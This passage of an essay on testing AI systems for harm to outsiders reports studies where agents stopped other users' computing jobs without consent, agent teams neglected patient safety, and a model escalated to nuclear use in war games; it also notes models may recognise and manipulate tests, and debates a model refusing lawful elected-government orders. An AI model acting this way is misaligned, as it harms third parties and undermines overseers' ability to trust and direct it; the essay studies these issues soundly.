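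GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of the games. An evaluator who had run only the open-ended games would have concluded that it was a safe and rather timid adviser.

These rates are not forecasts. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. One of the countries had a risk-taking leader, so some of the aggression may have come from a model playing its role well. A player won by knocking out the rival or by finishing ahead, which is an unrealistic way to score a nuclear war. People can be reckless in war games too, so the models' results should be compared with people's. Payne cites one such comparison, by Max Lamparth and colleagues,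 in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

The games also leave out the person an AI would advise. A test closer to the sabotage case would have a model advise a frightened but peaceful minister and would count expected deaths in both countries and in any third country the war spread to.

### When everyone has their own agent

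The economy of loyal AI systems also raises the question of what happens to a group when each member has a faithful agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios where users had to share something scarce. In one version, a single agent served all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other.

The table gives average results for Claude Opus 5, then Claude Sonnet 5. The percentages for the computing budget and the software release are shares of the best achievable result. The percentages for the clinic are the share of urgent cases the agents handled successfully.

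| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| A clinic's full calendar | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |
| A deadline for a software release | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |

In a fourth setting, with group food orders and travel bookings, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

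The agents mostly did not fight for their own users, so this result does not prove that loyal agents harm each other's users by fighting too hard. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four users to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents often booked an urgent patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. In the group orders, agents often paid before reading the others' messages. The single agent also had an advantage unrelated to loyalty, since it received every request in one place.

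Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic agents three simple instructions: book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, higher than for the single agent. More competent agents would therefore avoid much of this harm, so by the test used throughout these cases, the harm is partly a malfunction.

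In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it, so an evaluator who looked only at the total would have preferred the agents that interfered.

A road-choice experiment, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), found a similar problem with averages. Mixed groups of people and AI agents had lower total costs than groups of agents alone. But when agents were a large share of a mixed group, they had higher costs than the people, so anyone who had sent an agent would have been at a disadvantage. The paper recommends reporting costs separately for each type of participant.

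Of these experiments, the clinic scenarios already come closest to scoring outcomes for outsiders. A run counts as successful only if the agents both get the urgent patient an appointment in time and find a new one for the patient who had to give up the slot, who has no agent.

### When safety is nobody's job

Teams of AI agents can also do harm when all the agents serve the same user. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The agents could not do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases in the test group of 100 patients costs at least $1,445 per patient. They therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

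Some runs used a single agent, and others used a team of a manager and eight programmers, with each programmer writing one part of the software. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points for the two less capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of this on diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often, noticed harm to patients less often, and were less likely to fix it when they did notice it. The gap, averaged over the models, shrank from 24 points to 4 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours.

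Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's code.

The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. A team that behaves well on one task may therefore behave badly on another. The study tested only Claude models, so it doesn't show whether other companies' models do the same.

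In the system that US Special Operations Command wants for influence campaigns, one agent might read the online discussion, another write replies and a third test them on simulated audiences, but none would be assigned to check the effect on vaccination rates. The instructions in the sepsis task named the patients' safety as a goal, whereas in most of the six cases nobody mentioned the outsiders at all.

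### What better tests would measure

Evaluators could start by giving models lawful instructions from people with good motives. They could write each request in two versions that differ only in the reason given. For example, both versions could ask for a campaign against a rival's vaccine, one to hurt the people who would have taken it and the other to protect an alliance. If a model refused the first version 95 times out of 100 and the second 3 times out of 100, about 92 of the 95 refusals would depend on the stated motive, even though the campaign would do the same harm to its audience either way.

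The tests also need a separate score for effects on outsiders. *Moloch's Bargain* made a start by counting false claims as well as sales and votes. But accurate, slanted propaganda would pass a fact-check. A better score would measure how accurate readers' beliefs are afterwards, for example by asking them how often Chinese building projects fail.

Evaluators should test several agents together, each with a different user. The agents should preferably come from different developers, since identical models may cooperate or fail in ways that mixed groups do not. The runs should be long enough for rivals to respond, because a one-turn test would have missed the price punishments in the pricing experiments. Payne's games show that evaluators should also vary the deadlines.

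Some harms will appear only after release. Developers now watch mainly for customers who break the rules, but a landlord's conversation with a pricing model would look ordinary, and the harm would show up in other people's rents. Measuring that harm requires data from outside the company. A developer could, for example, introduce a pricing model in ten of twenty similar cities, agree with a regulator beforehand on which rents to track, and compare the two groups a year later. With a register of large deployments, researchers would not have to guess which firms use a model, as they did in the German petrol station study.

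### A worked example: two farms and a village

Suppose two farming cooperatives pump water from the same underground source, which also feeds a village's wells. The law sets no limit on pumping. Each cooperative tells its AI agent to earn as much as possible for its members and to obey the law. If the first pumps *a* units and the second *b*, their gains are

*a × (12 − a − b)* and *b × (12 − a − b)*

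The term in brackets shrinks as the total pumped rises, because the water level falls and pumping costs more. Each unit pumped also costs the village 4, because its shallow wells dry up. All these figures are invented. The evaluators run four versions of the test, and the table shows what perfectly competent agents would do in each if no season affected the next.

| Version | Water pumped | Farmers' total gain | Village's loss |
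|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents, each serving its own farmers | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| One joint agent serving all the farmers | 6 | 36 | 24 |
| Separate agents that also count the village's loss | 5.3 | 35.6 | 21.3 |
| One joint agent that also counts the village's loss | 4 | 32 | 16 |

In the first version, if one cooperative pumps 4 units, the other gains *a × (8 − a)* from pumping *a* units, which is highest when it pumps 4 too. Each then gains 16. The joint agent accounts for the damage each cooperative does to the other's water supply, so it pumps less and everyone benefits, including the village.

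The farmers gain the same amount in the first and last versions, but the village loses half as much in the last. An evaluation that measured only how well the agents served their users would rate the two versions equally.

A joint agent is not always better for outsiders, though. If its two users are the sellers in the simulated market described earlier, it will charge the monopoly price, and customers will lose more than the sellers gain. Evaluators should therefore not reward cooperation for its own sake, since restraint between rivals protects the village but harms the customers.

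Real models would not match these figures exactly, and the purpose of the test is to find the actual ones. The evaluators might run each version 30 times, for 40 seasons each time, with a drought in some runs to create pressure. They would put the village's losses in a public water report that the instructions don't mention, and record whether an agent reads it, tells its board and changes its plan. They would also need runs with human managers, because if people would pump 8 units as well, the AI has not made the village any worse off.

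### Why a good test may change little

Tests do not change incentives. If only the first cooperative's developer responds to the results, by training its agent to count the village's loss, that agent cuts its pumping to 1.3 units and the other agent raises its own to 5.3. The first cooperative's gain falls from 16 to about 7, the second's rises from 16 to about 28, and the village still loses 27. The first cooperative would probably change suppliers, and its members would have little reason to object. The test becomes much more useful if a regulator requires every supplier to pass it, perhaps through the outside evaluators Amodei wants inside the companies.

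Long tests with many agents are also expensive. A single run through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together*, with a separate Opus 5 agent for each user, processes about 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Thirty repetitions would take about 100 billion. Anthropic also acknowledges in its policy that models may increasingly be able to recognise a test and manipulate the result. Even an agent that is not trying to deceive might take more care of the village if it detects that it is being tested.

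It is also unclear what a model should do once it has identified the harm. Suppose voters elect a government that promises to break up foreign scam gangs, parliament passes a law to do so, and the model refuses to help because it rates the danger to innocent businesses abroad as too high. The unelected company staff who trained the model would in effect have overruled the voters. But the owners of those businesses had no vote, and a model that never refuses removes a check that soldiers and officials have sometimes provided by refusing orders.

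In most cases a warning is probably better than a refusal. The model could estimate the harm to outsiders, record it, and require a named official to accept it before the work continues. Officials could still ignore the warning, as commanders did in the Sinovac campaign, but a written estimate would make it harder to say afterwards that nobody was considering public health. The model would still refuse in extreme cases, though people would disagree about which cases are extreme.

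Secrecy makes safety evaluations harder. If an army runs a model on a classified network, the developer may never see the instructions or results, or learn who was affected. Monitoring for manipulation after release, which OpenAI prefers, is least convincing here because the developer may be unable to see how the model is used. Testing before delivery has limited value, since the customer can later add its own data, tools and instructions. Inspectors with security clearances could check the finished system, but they would have to answer to someone other than the officers running it.

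### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government and Anthropic have already gone to court over who sets the limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to military systems.

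The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described it in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

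Both sides can claim to be acting for the public. A defence department answers to an elected president and has good reason not to let a supplier decide what it may do in a war. But if a company knows its model's weaknesses, it also has good reason not to let the model choose whom to kill. Anthropic's conditions would have protected foreigners only in part, mainly through the limit on weapons, because it objected only to surveillance of Americans.

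The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This reasoning matters well beyond those two uses, because a developer needs the same ability to train a model to notice outsiders, warn officials about them or refuse an extreme order. If governments treat such influence as a defect in a supplier, the developers whose models do best on the tests proposed here could find it hardest to sell to the customers who most need those models. Congress could avoid this by writing the limits into law, so that they apply to the Pentagon whichever company supplies the model.
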